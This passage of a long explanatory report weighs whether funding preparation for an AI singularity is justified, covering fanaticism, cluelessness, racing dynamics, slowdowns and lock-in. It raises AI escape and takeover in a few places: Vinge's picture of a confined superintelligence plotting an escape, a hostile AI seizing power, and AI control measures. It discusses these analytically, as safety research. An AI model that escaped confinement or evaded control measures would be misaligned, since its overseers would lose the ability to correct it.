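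His positive argument is that rejecting fanaticism makes judgments inconsistent. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough people is better than saving one person for certain, but that no number of people would make it better than saving 1,000. If we multiply the numbers of people on both sides of the first comparison by 1,000, the verdict changes, although the choice has the same structure. The only way to avoid this is to say that a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize is never better than a certain benefit, however small. But then, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

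Fanaticism has its own problem. Suppose a game awards 2 units of value with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A player who follows expected value would trade any prize the game awarded for another turn, so by that standard the game is better than every one of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatical theory allows a game like this if it accepts transitivity and one other very weak assumption.

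They also show that fanatics must put infinite goods first. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite number of happy lives beats a guaranteed good, the same chance of infinitely many happy lives must beat it too. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, adds that nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible. It would also be suspiciously convenient if every act had exactly the same chance of producing it. A consistent fanatic would therefore ignore how many lives could fit on Earth or in the galaxy and spend the $100 million on whatever most raised the chance of infinite value. That would be work on a singularity only if it raised the chance more than anything else did.

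### Ways to resist long shots

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. One of his reasons, according to Wilkinson, is that people live only once. Following expected value gives good results over a long enough series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because how the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and some of their unlikely bets will succeed.

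A threshold is also hard to define. A 50% chance of ten happy years covers a huge number of ways those years could go, each extremely unlikely, so a planner who applied the threshold to each one separately would ignore the whole prospect. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by applying the threshold to the best and worst ends of the range of results, taken together. The repaired rule still has strange effects near the threshold. A chance just below it of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 can still outweigh any certain good if the prize is big enough.

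Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a better reason for ignoring some chances. Evidence is often too coarse to settle the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and it may sometimes be reasonable to round that probability down to zero. The cutoff for rounding down then depends on the quality of the evidence. A one-in-a-million estimate is well founded if it comes from the rules of a lottery, but may be guesswork if it concerns AI.

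Another option is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose a world with N good lives has a value of N ÷ (N + 10 billion), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. If the count starts at zero, 20,000 lives are worth about 0.000002, so no prize with a probability below 1 in 500,000 can beat them. This blocks the mugger's offer, but the probability limit depends on where the count starts. If the planner also counts 100 billion people who lived in the past, the world is already close to the ceiling, and the limit falls to about 1 in 5.5 million. The right way to spend $100 million would then depend on the size of past populations, such as ancient Egypt's, which the money can't affect.

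Beckstead and Thomas add that a ceiling on value can also let a tiny chance decide what we do. They imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If it was terrible, helping even a few people adds much more. So the citizens might have to prefer a policy that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, to one that would almost certainly help everyone.

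Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that the fault often lies in the estimates. He treated an estimate as a noisy measurement, which a donor should combine with a prior, meaning what the donor would expect from similar projects before seeing the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the closer the answer should stay to the prior. If both follow bell curves, the formula is

adjusted benefit = X ÷ (1 + s²),

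where X is how far the estimated benefit exceeds that of a typical project, and s is the estimate's margin of error. The unit for both is the normal spread between projects. Suppose the margin of error is always as large as the estimate. An estimate of 1 then shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001. Beyond a certain point, the more impressive the claim, the less it should move the donor.

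This result depends on the bell curve, which makes extraordinarily good projects almost impossible from the start. If projects differ by factors of ten or a hundred, a bell curve may better describe the logarithm of their benefits. If the prior and the estimate are equally uncertain, a claim of 10 billion times the typical benefit then shrinks to a median of 100,000 times, which is still enormous. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with similar advice. A friend tells Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations, and the two consider how far this would protect him from future muggers.

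Karnofsky's approach helps the planner, whose least certain number is δ, the effect of the money on the risk. The planner can keep using expected value to decide and still distrust an estimate of δ that rests on little more than a guess. The approach doesn't help with the devil, whose odds are known exactly.

### Which long shots are compulsory?

The devil's trades seem to force a choice between accepting every long shot and drawing an arbitrary line. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a middle way based on a principle almost nobody disputes. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching at least one. On Tarsney's theory, people may choose any option that no other option dominates.

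This seems far too permissive. A gamble might have a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of losing one. Its expected value is half a life saved, but it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is more likely to avoid a loss. Tarsney found that the answer changes once people account for their uncertainty about everything else in the world.

Suppose the planner cares about the total value of the world and has only a vague idea of what it is. If the uncertainty is broad enough, neighbouring ranges one life wide all have almost the same chance, c, of containing the total without the gamble. For any target, the gamble raises the total from below the target to at least the target if it saves two lives and the total would otherwise have been up to two short, which has a probability of ½ × 2c = c. It lowers the total from at least the target to below it if it costs a life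 and the total would otherwise have been less than one above the target, which has a probability of ½ × c. So the gamble improves the chance of reaching any given target, and the planner has to take it.

The effect is much weaker for long shots. In Tarsney's example, the planner is 95% sure of the world's total value to within a range of 1,000 lives, which is absurdly precise. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of losing one life. If it might also save two lives, its expected value is positive once the chance of saving them exceeds 25%, and the gamble becomes compulsory at about 25.2%. If it might save 2,000 lives instead, its expected value is positive above 0.025%, but the gamble becomes compulsory only at about 0.3%, which is 12 times as high.

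When a planner must choose between saving one life for certain and a chance of saving an astronomical number, taking the gamble becomes compulsory at a probability of roughly 1 divided by the width of the planner's uncertainty. Tarsney thinks this width is at least a billion lives, so the threshold is about one in a billion or lower. People are allowed to turn down a 10^−30 chance of 10^52 future lives, even though its expected value is enormous.

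The planner would give up 20,000 lives, so the threshold is about 20,000 times higher, or roughly 1 in 50,000. Taking a 1 in 200,000 chance of saving 8 billion people would then be optional, although its expected value is twice that of the bed nets. If the planner's uncertainty were a trillion lives wide, taking the same chance would be required. Tarsney expects the actual uncertainty to be very wide, because nobody knows how many galaxies lie beyond the observable universe, or how many of them contain life.

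It is odd that ignorance about distant galaxies should affect what a donor ought to do on Earth. Wilkinson turns this oddity into an argument for fanaticism. Someone who rejects fanaticism and is very uncertain how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley can be required to take a long shot, even though they know that they would stop thinking it better if they learned the truth, whatever it was. Tarsney's theory faces a milder version of this problem, since learning more would make the long shot optional but not wrong. In his later book, *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), Tarsney defends a similar compromise, in which rational people may take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but not the strongest forms of fanaticism or its opposite.

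### Is preparing for a singularity a long shot?

Many current forecasts put the chance of a singularity well above 1%. If they are anywhere near right, the singularity itself is not comparable to the mugger's magic powers, as critics sometimes suggest, because no sensible threshold would lead governments to ignore a 20% chance of something so large. But a planner's threshold would apply to the chance that the money changes the outcome, which is p × δ. If p is 20% and the money would change the outcome of one singularity in 100,000, that chance is 1 in 500,000.

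Small chances of making a difference are common in ordinary life. The EA Forum article argues that working to prevent existential catastrophes is not fundamentally different from voting. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of 50 million people. The vote is worth $5,000 to the public in expectation, and few people would call the voter a fanatic. Safety engineering works the same way. A seat belt almost never matters on any one journey, but it would be foolish to leave it off for that reason.

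Acting on these small chances is unobjectionable because all the votes together decide the election, and all the journeys together include many crashes. The chances can also be estimated from records of close elections and road deaths, rather than guessed. And voting or wearing a seat belt takes little effort, whereas the planner would be giving up 20,000 lives. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing helmets and seat belts isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

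The planner's grant could also be part of a larger programme. Suppose each of 100 grants of $100 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and the effects add up to a reduction of 1 in 1,000. If every donor ignored chances below 1 in 10,000, nobody would fund any of the grants, and the world would lose a programme that everyone thought worth having. Anyone who uses a threshold should therefore apply it to the whole programme. Some programmes would still fall below it, because 100 grants that each have a 1 in 500 billion chance of preventing catastrophe have only a 1 in 5 billion chance together.

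If a million people each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of benefiting from a seat belt, some of them almost certainly will. The 100 grants, by contrast, all concern the same event, so there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the whole $10 billion prevents nothing. Wilkinson's point that taking long shots works out well over many decisions applies only when there are many separate gambles, and a singularity would probably happen only once. A government that also worked on pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids would have more separate chances to succeed, though still far fewer than a country full of drivers.

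If only people alive today count, preparation needs a 1 in 400,000 chance of making the difference to match bed nets. That chance is small, but much larger than the vote's chance in the example. Counting future lives as well does not by itself make someone a fanatic. A planner who expects the money to prevent a catastrophe in 1 out of 1,000 singularities can count every future life without relying on a tiny probability. If the planner instead puts the chance at 1 in 50 billion, they are relying on one, much as Pascal would be in the alley.

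## If no one can see past a singularity, how can it guide action?

In the expected-value calculations, the planner's $100 million either lowers the risk of catastrophe or does nothing, but it could also raise the risk. Better safety tools might encourage a reckless company to move faster, and a rule that slowed down a careful developer might let a careless one get ahead.

The scale of a singularity makes it harder to know which actions would help and which would do harm. Engineers can judge flood defences because water and concrete will behave next year as they do now. If a singularity changed everything, much of what people know about the world would stop applying. An advocate who says the change would be total gives people more reason to care about the result, but also weakens any claim that a particular act today would improve it.

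### Vinge's wall

Vinge first noticed the problem in fiction. Writers who tried to work out in detail what technology might do felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed unknowable civilisations millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations reached the unknowable within decades. Vinge thought people would understand the superhuman minds beyond the wall about as well as goldfish understand people.

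In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and the argument continued for two weeks on a mailing list. Vinge was used to hearing that nobody could build a machine as intelligent as a person, but this time the most common objection was to his claim that no one can see past the singularity.

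Bostrom pointed out that Vinge's claim was a strong one. Knowing little about the world after a singularity is different from being unable to learn anything about it in advance. Anyone who believed such knowledge was impossible would have no reason to try to steer a singularity, because they could never tell whether an act today would make the result better or worse.

Hanson thought forecasts get gradually harder with distance, as they always have. On the same mailing list that July, he had objected that a special date beyond which all forecasts fail is a much stronger claim (Hanson, 1998). He also rejected the comparison with goldfish, because people can think abstractly, which goldfish seem unable to do, and groups of people already understand things that no single member does. Sandberg worried more about how the idea affected discussion. People who say that nobody can predict anything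 after a singularity tend to stop there, much as a believer might stop at the will of God, and the idea can leave them feeling helpless.

In reply, Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" for complete unknowability, though his intuition still favoured it. He defended the milder claim that progress in a world with superhuman minds would be harder to understand than any past progress. He also approved of speculation, because comparing scenarios could show people which symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest. He thought such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow.

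Vinge expected progress to stall if engineers kept building software by deterministic methods, and he saw a turn to less predictable, more biological methods as one sign that a singularity was coming. That sign has since appeared, in that today's leading AI models are neural networks, which developers train rather than write line by line. But Vinge was forecasting the years before a singularity, when people are still doing the engineering.

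The mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) included a more hopeful comparison with animals. Hal Finney observed that butterflies avoid large creatures, including people, and that lice and cockroaches thrive alongside us. These insects don't understand people, but their instincts suit the few parts of human behaviour they encounter, and people might similarly predict a few things about superintelligence. But instincts that may save a butterfly from a net don't help it when someone drains its marsh. Partial predictions about a superintelligence are useful only if they include what matters for our survival.

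### What might still be foreseen

A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win, because the beginner knows the grandmaster is trying to win. Bostrom reasoned similarly about superintelligence. Unless its makers made a serious mistake, a superintelligence would have the values they gave it, and it would have no reason to change the most basic ones. Its technology would let it reshape the world to suit those values. Only a few sets of values are likely to be common among the most influential people at the time, and each set has an end state that contains as much as possible of what those people want. Bostrom therefore proposed the "track hypothesis", that the future would follow one of a few tracks and, once on a track, would continue to its end.

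If Bostrom is right, a planner can act without knowing in detail what follows a singularity, as long as they know that one set of values leads to a better outcome than another and that some action today makes the better set more likely to prevail.

The reasoning can fail at several points. Nobody has ever given values to a superintelligence, so the serious mistake that Bostrom treated as an exception may be quite likely, and planners could then learn little from the makers' values. Several powerful groups might have to compromise, leaving the world on no single track. Many values are also too vague to determine an end state. Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximize pleasure might be unable to work out what it would build. The track hypothesis is therefore more useful for deciding what to worry about than for predicting what will happen.

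Bostrom suspected that independent agents might not be competing after a singularity, but he thought that if they were, economics would predict some of their behaviour. For example, if a machine can do a job for $5,000 a year, competition will push the pay for that job towards $5,000, however intelligent the machine is. This forecast holds only if property is secure and agents can't agree to stop competing, and a singularity might remove either condition. On the track hypothesis, who controls the first superintelligence and what they want matter most, whereas under lasting competition, the rules that bind all the competitors matter more. The planner has to foresee which of these worlds is coming before using either forecast.

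The physicist Michael Nielsen looked for a basis for prediction in the laws of physics and computation. As far as anyone knows, even a superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light. Computer scientists have proved that some problems take impractically long to solve on any ordinary or quantum computer. Nielsen added that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 US presidential election, but the odds were clearly in Clinton's favour.

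Physical limits are reliable, but most don't help the planner choose. The speed of light, for example, would limit a kind superintelligence and a cruel one alike. A limit guides action only when it gives the planner a reason to prefer one option over another. If physics ruled out a certain weapon, for instance, the planner could avoid spending money on defenses against it.

### Help or harm?

Suppose the planner's programme has a chance h of lowering the risk of catastrophe by δ, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. On average, it lowers the risk by

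h × δ − (1 − h) × δ = (2h − 1) × δ.

The programme's expected value is therefore multiplied by 2h − 1. With a 10% chance of a singularity and 8 billion lives at stake, the break-even points against bed nets are as follows:

| Chance that the programme helps | Share of its value that remains | δ needed to match bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 90% | 80% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 75% | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
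| 60% | 20% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 51% | 2% | 1 in 800 |
| 50% | None | No δ is enough |

A programme that is only slightly more likely to help than to harm has to be 50 times as powerful as one that is sure to help to do as much good on average. The table also assumes that success would lower the risk as much as failure would raise it. If failure would raise the risk three times as much as success would lower it, the programme has to help more than 75% of the time to do more good than harm on average.

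Counting future generations makes a programme easier to justify, but it also multiplies the harm the programme could do. With 10^16 lives at stake and a 51% chance of helping, the break-even δ is one in a billion. If δ is one in a million, a programme with a 51% chance of helping saves 20 million lives in expectation, and one with a 49% chance loses 20 million. It is hard to see how anyone could tell the two programmes apart.

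### Cluelessness

Philosophers call a general form of this problem cluelessness, the inability to tell whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. James Lenman used it as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. If people have almost no idea what most of those consequences will be, they can hardly use them to decide what to do.

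Hilary Greaves distinguished simple cases from complex ones. If you delay a stranger for ten seconds, you may change which children are eventually born, and one of them could become a tyrant, but not delaying the stranger could have the same result. Since nothing favours either possibility, Greaves treats them as equally likely, and they cancel out. In complex cases, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A grant for AI safety may prevent accidents but may also speed up a race, and the difficulty of comparing these effects doesn't justify treating them as equal. Lok Lam Yim, in a 2019 note listed on PhilArchive, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes.

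For complex cases, the planner might replace a single probability with a range. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) considers the maximality rule, which counts one option as better than another only if its expected value is higher on every reasonable assignment of probabilities. Suppose δ is 1 in 1,000 and the planner can say only that h lies between 45% and 60%. With 8 billion lives at stake and a 10% chance of a singularity, the programme's expected value lies anywhere from 80,000 lives lost to 160,000 saved. Bed nets save 20,000, so neither option is better on every assignment and the rule permits both. Raising the stakes doesn't settle the choice, because it widens the range in both directions.

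Bed nets aren't automatically the better choice either for a planner who counts the distant future. If 10^16 lives are at stake, changing humanity's chance of survival by two in a trillion matters as much as the 20,000 lives the nets save. Children who survive malaria add to the population and the economy, and faster growth could make a later catastrophe more or less likely. Mogensen concludes that many priority rankings from effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, conflict with reasonable assumptions about deciding under uncertainty. A planner who counts only people alive today avoids much of this difficulty with bed nets, but still has to decide whether preparation helps.

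### Outcomes nobody has imagined

To use a range of probabilities, a planner still needs a list of possible outcomes. *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 mailing-list post by one of Hanson's allies, distinguishes failing to predict what will happen from failing to imagine what could happen. People in 1898 could not predict how 1998 would turn out, but Benjamin Franklin had thought of cryonics, the preservation of bodies for later revival, long before 1898. In this account, Vinge's real worry was that people would be unable to imagine the possibilities at all.

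In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) turns this worry into an argument. Some outcomes have never occurred to us, and we can describe many others only in outline. "A superintelligence with the wrong goals takes over" could mean that it fills all of reachable space with paperclips, or that it leaves 1% of that space to people. Suppose the first outcome is worth nothing and the second is worth 1% of the best future. If the second has a 20% chance, the expected value of a takeover is 0.2% of the best future; if it has an 80% chance, the expected value is 0.8%. DiGiovanni sees no reason to choose one figure over the other.

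DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unimagined outcomes cancel out, because each new discovery upsets the balance. Suppose someone campaigning for the welfare of AI systems realises that public sympathy could help a hostile AI gain power. This new danger suggests that there may be others, but nobody knows how much weight to give that suggestion. The possibilities people think of are also a biased sample, because they depend on what interests them and whom they talk to.

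A programme can therefore fail because the outcome it aims for is no better than the alternative, or because it doesn't achieve a good aim. DiGiovanni's main example is AI control, meaning safeguards that limit the damage AI systems can do even if they try to cause it. Such work might prevent a takeover, but it might also make companies complacent or draw researchers away from something better. In another example, a programme moves 10% of the probability from rule by a hostile AI to rule by benevolent people, and 1% from the hostile AI to malevolent people. The programme does harm on balance if rule by malevolent people is worse than rule by the hostile AI by more than ten times the margin by which rule by benevolent people is better.

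Greaves and MacAskill accept that probabilities may be imprecise but deny that this undermines strong longtermism. They think that on any reasonable assignment of probabilities, work on AI risk would save more than 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation, or more than 1,000 lives for the planner's $100 million. DiGiovanni says they underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

DiGiovanni's later summary, *Cluelessness* (2026), addresses a long list of objections to the argument. One is that our best guesses need only be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that success with near-term forecasts is weak evidence about cosmic ones, and that it is unclear how to weigh that evidence against known biases. Another objection is that clueless people may as well carry on as before. But honesty and compassion still give them reasons to act, and those reasons may favour a different course.

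The argument is strongest against people who want to count every being in the universe, however distant. A planner can consider only the people now alive, and can know that everyone's death would be terrible for them without comparing human and machine civilisations a million years from now. That settles much of the doubt about the target, but the planner still needs evidence that the programme makes those deaths less likely.

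In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for replies to the argument, which drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won first prize for showing that imprecise probabilities can still rule some options out. Suppose that on one assignment of probabilities, programme A is expected to save ten lives and programme B to lose ten, and on another the results are reversed. Programme C is expected to lose one life on both. C does better than B on the first assignment and better than A on the second, so neither programme beats it on both. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of zero on both assignments, which is better than C. This rules out C but doesn't decide between A and B.

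Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposed degrees of preference instead of a yes-or-no rule. One of his measures divides the distance between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the planner, preparation has a midpoint of 40,000 lives and a half-width of 120,000, so the score is (40,000 − 20,000) ÷ 120,000, or about 0.17 in favour of preparation. But if the upper limit for h is 55% instead of 60%, the score becomes −0.25, which favours bed nets. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, thought the edges of such ranges were too fuzzy for the method to give much guidance, and this example supports his view. He and the other two judges, Mogensen and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds.

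### Acting without a clear view

Planners who can't foresee the result can look for acts that help in many scenarios. Mitchell Porter suggested in 1998 that people list the questions on which scenarios differ and draw a grid with a cell for every combination of answers. An act that helped in most likely cells would be a good choice even if nobody knew which scenario would happen. However, ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 cells, and someone has to judge how likely each one is and whether the act helps there. The grid also leaves out any question nobody thought to ask.

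Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagined an altruist in 1800 who promoted peace, reflection and cooperative institutions. Those choices would probably have done good over the next two centuries, although the altruist could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons. DiGiovanni objects that human biology and ordinary economic forces still shaped those centuries, and a singularity might change both. The example is some evidence in favor of broad improvements like these, but that evidence is weakest for a singularity.

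Keeping options open requires less foresight. A planner who avoids irreversible steps leaves the decision to people who may know more. This works only if those people are still in control and want roughly what the planner wants. It can also be hard to tell which steps are irreversible. Even waiting a year would be irreversible if a rival built a superintelligence in the meantime.

A study can be worth funding even when the planner has no idea whether a programme helps. Suppose h is 50%, δ is 1 in 1,000, and the programme would either save or lose 800,000 lives in expectation. Researchers study it first and are right 60% of the time. After a favourable verdict, the programme would save an expected 160,000 lives, which is 20% (60% minus 40%) of 800,000, so the planner funds it. After an unfavourable verdict, the planner buys bed nets instead and saves 20,000. On average, the planner saves 90,000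 lives with the study and 20,000 without it, ignoring the study's cost. But if the researchers are right only 51% of the time, the programme would save an expected 16,000 lives even after a favourable verdict. That is fewer than the bed nets would save, so the planner would buy bed nets whatever the verdict, and the study would be useless.

So the planner also has to know how good the researchers' judgment is. Forecasters usually judge this by comparing past predictions with results, but nobody has results from a singularity. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often people discovered important considerations they had overlooked. If a method was much less accurate in fields where such discoveries were more common, the planner would have good reason not to trust it on a singularity.

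## Can anyone now change how a singularity turns out?

The $100 million is wasted if it can't change how a singularity turns out, even if the planner knows which outcomes would be better and which programme points towards them. The Sun, for example, is slowly growing brighter and will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. Few losses could be larger, but nobody asks for money to prevent this one because no one alive can do anything about it. In the planner's formula, the size of the stakes makes no difference if δ, the effect of the money on the risk, is zero.

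People can still prepare for events they can't influence. Farmers store food for the winter, and a government that thought a singularity unstoppable could still reform its unemployment insurance. But the case for giving a singularity priority rests mainly on avoiding catastrophe, and no insurance scheme would help if a singularity led to extinction.

If a singularity is inevitable, that by itself makes influence over it more valuable. Counting only people alive today, the planner's break-even δ falls from 1 in 40,000 at a 10% chance of a singularity to 1 in 400,000 if a singularity is certain. People often argue that we are helpless because a singularity is inevitable, but they also need to show that nobody can change how it goes.

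### The pull of competition

Vinge argued that a ban would only ensure that someone else built superhuman machines first, even if every government feared them. He also doubted that people could make such machines safe. He compared a confined machine to a person locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about 2,700 years to plan an escape for each day's worth of thinking the captors did. He thought built-in rules would not help either, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour machines without them.

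The pressure to race has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison Axios draws in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a simple example with two companies, each gains 3 units if both slow down and 1 unit if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company gains one unit more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 1 unit instead of 3.

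People inside the companies describe their position similarly. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces the July appeal to governments, in which 1,224 signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Being Against Handoverism*, also by thezvi, quotes Ruxandra Teslo on a feeling of helplessness among people who build AI, some of whom want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

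An outside force could change the result. If a government fined each company 2 units for racing, the payoff from racing alone would fall from 4 to 2, and slowing down would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But the government would have to be able to detect racing, and no world government exists to fine countries. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". A company can easily praise a rival's essay without acting on it, so this is weak evidence that the companies would slow down. It does suggest that agreement is harder to reach between governments than between companies.

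Vinge thought people could still set the initial conditions. He wanted more work on amplifying human intelligence, for example through teams of people and computers, so that humans would take part in the transition. He had hoped to find this route clearly safer but ended up unsure, partly because amplified individuals might become "a rather sinister elite".

### What would slowing down buy?

Noah Smith also updated the argument for helplessness in his November essay on "little local Singularities". He is a little more hopeful than Vinge because he thinks governments could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but he doesn't believe they could halt it. He reckons that halving the pace would delay an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037.

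The arithmetic is simple. If an explosion is T years away and progress slows to a fraction f of its present speed, the delay is

T × (1/f − 1).

If an explosion is T years away at the current speed of progress, halving that speed delays it by T years, and cutting the speed to a quarter delays it by 3T. Slowing down therefore delays the explosion least when it is already close, which is probably when governments would be most willing to impose a slowdown.

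Smith considers a few years a minor gain for anyone who expects a catastrophe, but the gain is minor only if people can do very little with the time. If the chance that a singularity ends in catastrophe is 20%, and each extra year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk, two more years lower the chance to 16.2% and five lower it to 11.8%. Even the two-year reduction, 3.8 percentage points, is about 1,500 times the δ of 1 in 40,000 that the planner needs. The tenth is an invented figure, and nobody has measured how quickly preparation lowers the risk.

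Smith also argues that people today can do very little to change the outcome. Much of the preparation would be alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In Smith's view, a sudden intelligence explosion would make this research obsolete at once and the superintelligence would decide its own alignment, so extra years of preparation would remove almost no risk.

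But the AI that begins an explosion already has some goals, and Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have no reason to change its most basic ones. If he is right, early work could matter more than anything done later. How much it matters depends on how well goals survive as each generation of machines builds the next. If goals have a 99% chance of surviving each handover, they have an 82% chance of surviving 20 handovers. At 90% per handover, the chance of surviving all 20 is only 12%, and early work is mostly lost. Smith's argument is also weaker if the explosion is slower, because people would have time to use each generation of AI to check the next.

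The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, agrees with Smith that a delay of a year or two would not be enough. It proposes putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan depends on cooperation between the United States and China, and Semafor's *View* compared it to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the project's Eli Lifland defends the plan's ambition by arguing that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down at home would probably not be enough.

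### What people can't leave to superintelligence

Some people who expect superintelligence think only alignment is worth working on now. They argue that if alignment fails, AI will take over and other preparations will be useless, and if it succeeds, superintelligence can solve the remaining problems better than we can. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this reasoning. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, searching for drugs without AI helps only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which would probably arrive late.

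Other problems will arrive before superintelligence can help solve them. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI has an easier task when it helps willing, already powerful people than when it acts alone. A later superintelligence could not reverse the seizure if the group controlled it.

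Sometimes the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem itself. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how large their drone armies become. They may also reach a major agreement on outer space by about 2027. The last one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, but this is limited evidence that a new one would hold, because nobody has yet been able to get rich by breaking the rules on asteroids.

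Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn a subject before they can judge advice about it. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may have taken office well before. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour helping responsible people into those positions now, though supporters of rival candidates will disagree about who counts as responsible.

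Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to superintelligence, one with an 80% chance of winning and the other with 20%. They could agree in advance to divide the world's resources 80–20, whoever wins. If the value of resources rises with the square root of a country's share, the agreement is worth 0.89 to the favourite, compared with 0.80 without it, and 0.45 to the underdog, compared with 0.20, so both have reason to sign. But if the favourite wins, it would prefer to break the agreement, because keeping everything is worth 1 and sharing is worth 0.89. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, though they think AI could help.

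People can also influence when superintelligence becomes useful and who gets to use it. Collecting good data or rewriting procurement rules might give officials AI advice a few months sooner, which could matter a great deal if a decade's events happened in one year. These examples show that opportunities exist, but not how much $100 million would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting an explosion earlier, so that it has less room to accelerate later, whereas Amodei wants to slow AI down. Both proposals aim to make the fastest period of change easier to manage.

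### How early choices could last

An early choice matters far more if later generations can't undo it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could make some choices extremely hard to undo. They think that once AI can match people at nearly all intellectual work, an institution could preserve a detailed set of values without losing any information and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

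Regimes today change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. An institution run by AI could store its founding values digitally, keep copies in many places and compare its current systems with the originals. Errors would be easy to correct by comparing copies. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three independent copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. The institution would also need to interpret its values correctly in new situations. For this it could consult AI systems that reason as its founders did, and restore any that drifted.

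The institution would also have to survive its enemies, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who call Finnveden and colleagues' work the best extended discussion of lock-in, add that AI could enforce treaties indefinitely, even if every country that signed came to regret signing.

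Small differences in stability add up over such long periods. A regime with a 20% chance of falling each century has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of lasting 10,000 years, while a regime with a 0.1% chance of falling each century has a 90% chance of lasting that long.

Finnveden and colleagues mainly claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. Someone would have to want it and have enough power to impose it. A planner's early choice would also have to survive until lock-in happens. A new norm with a 10% chance of being abandoned each year has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. A charity might therefore shape an excellent rule in 2027 and have no effect on the constitution that a victorious government writes in 2037.

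### Measuring one delay

Influence on a singularity is hard to measure, but forecasters have estimated the effect of one recent decision. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

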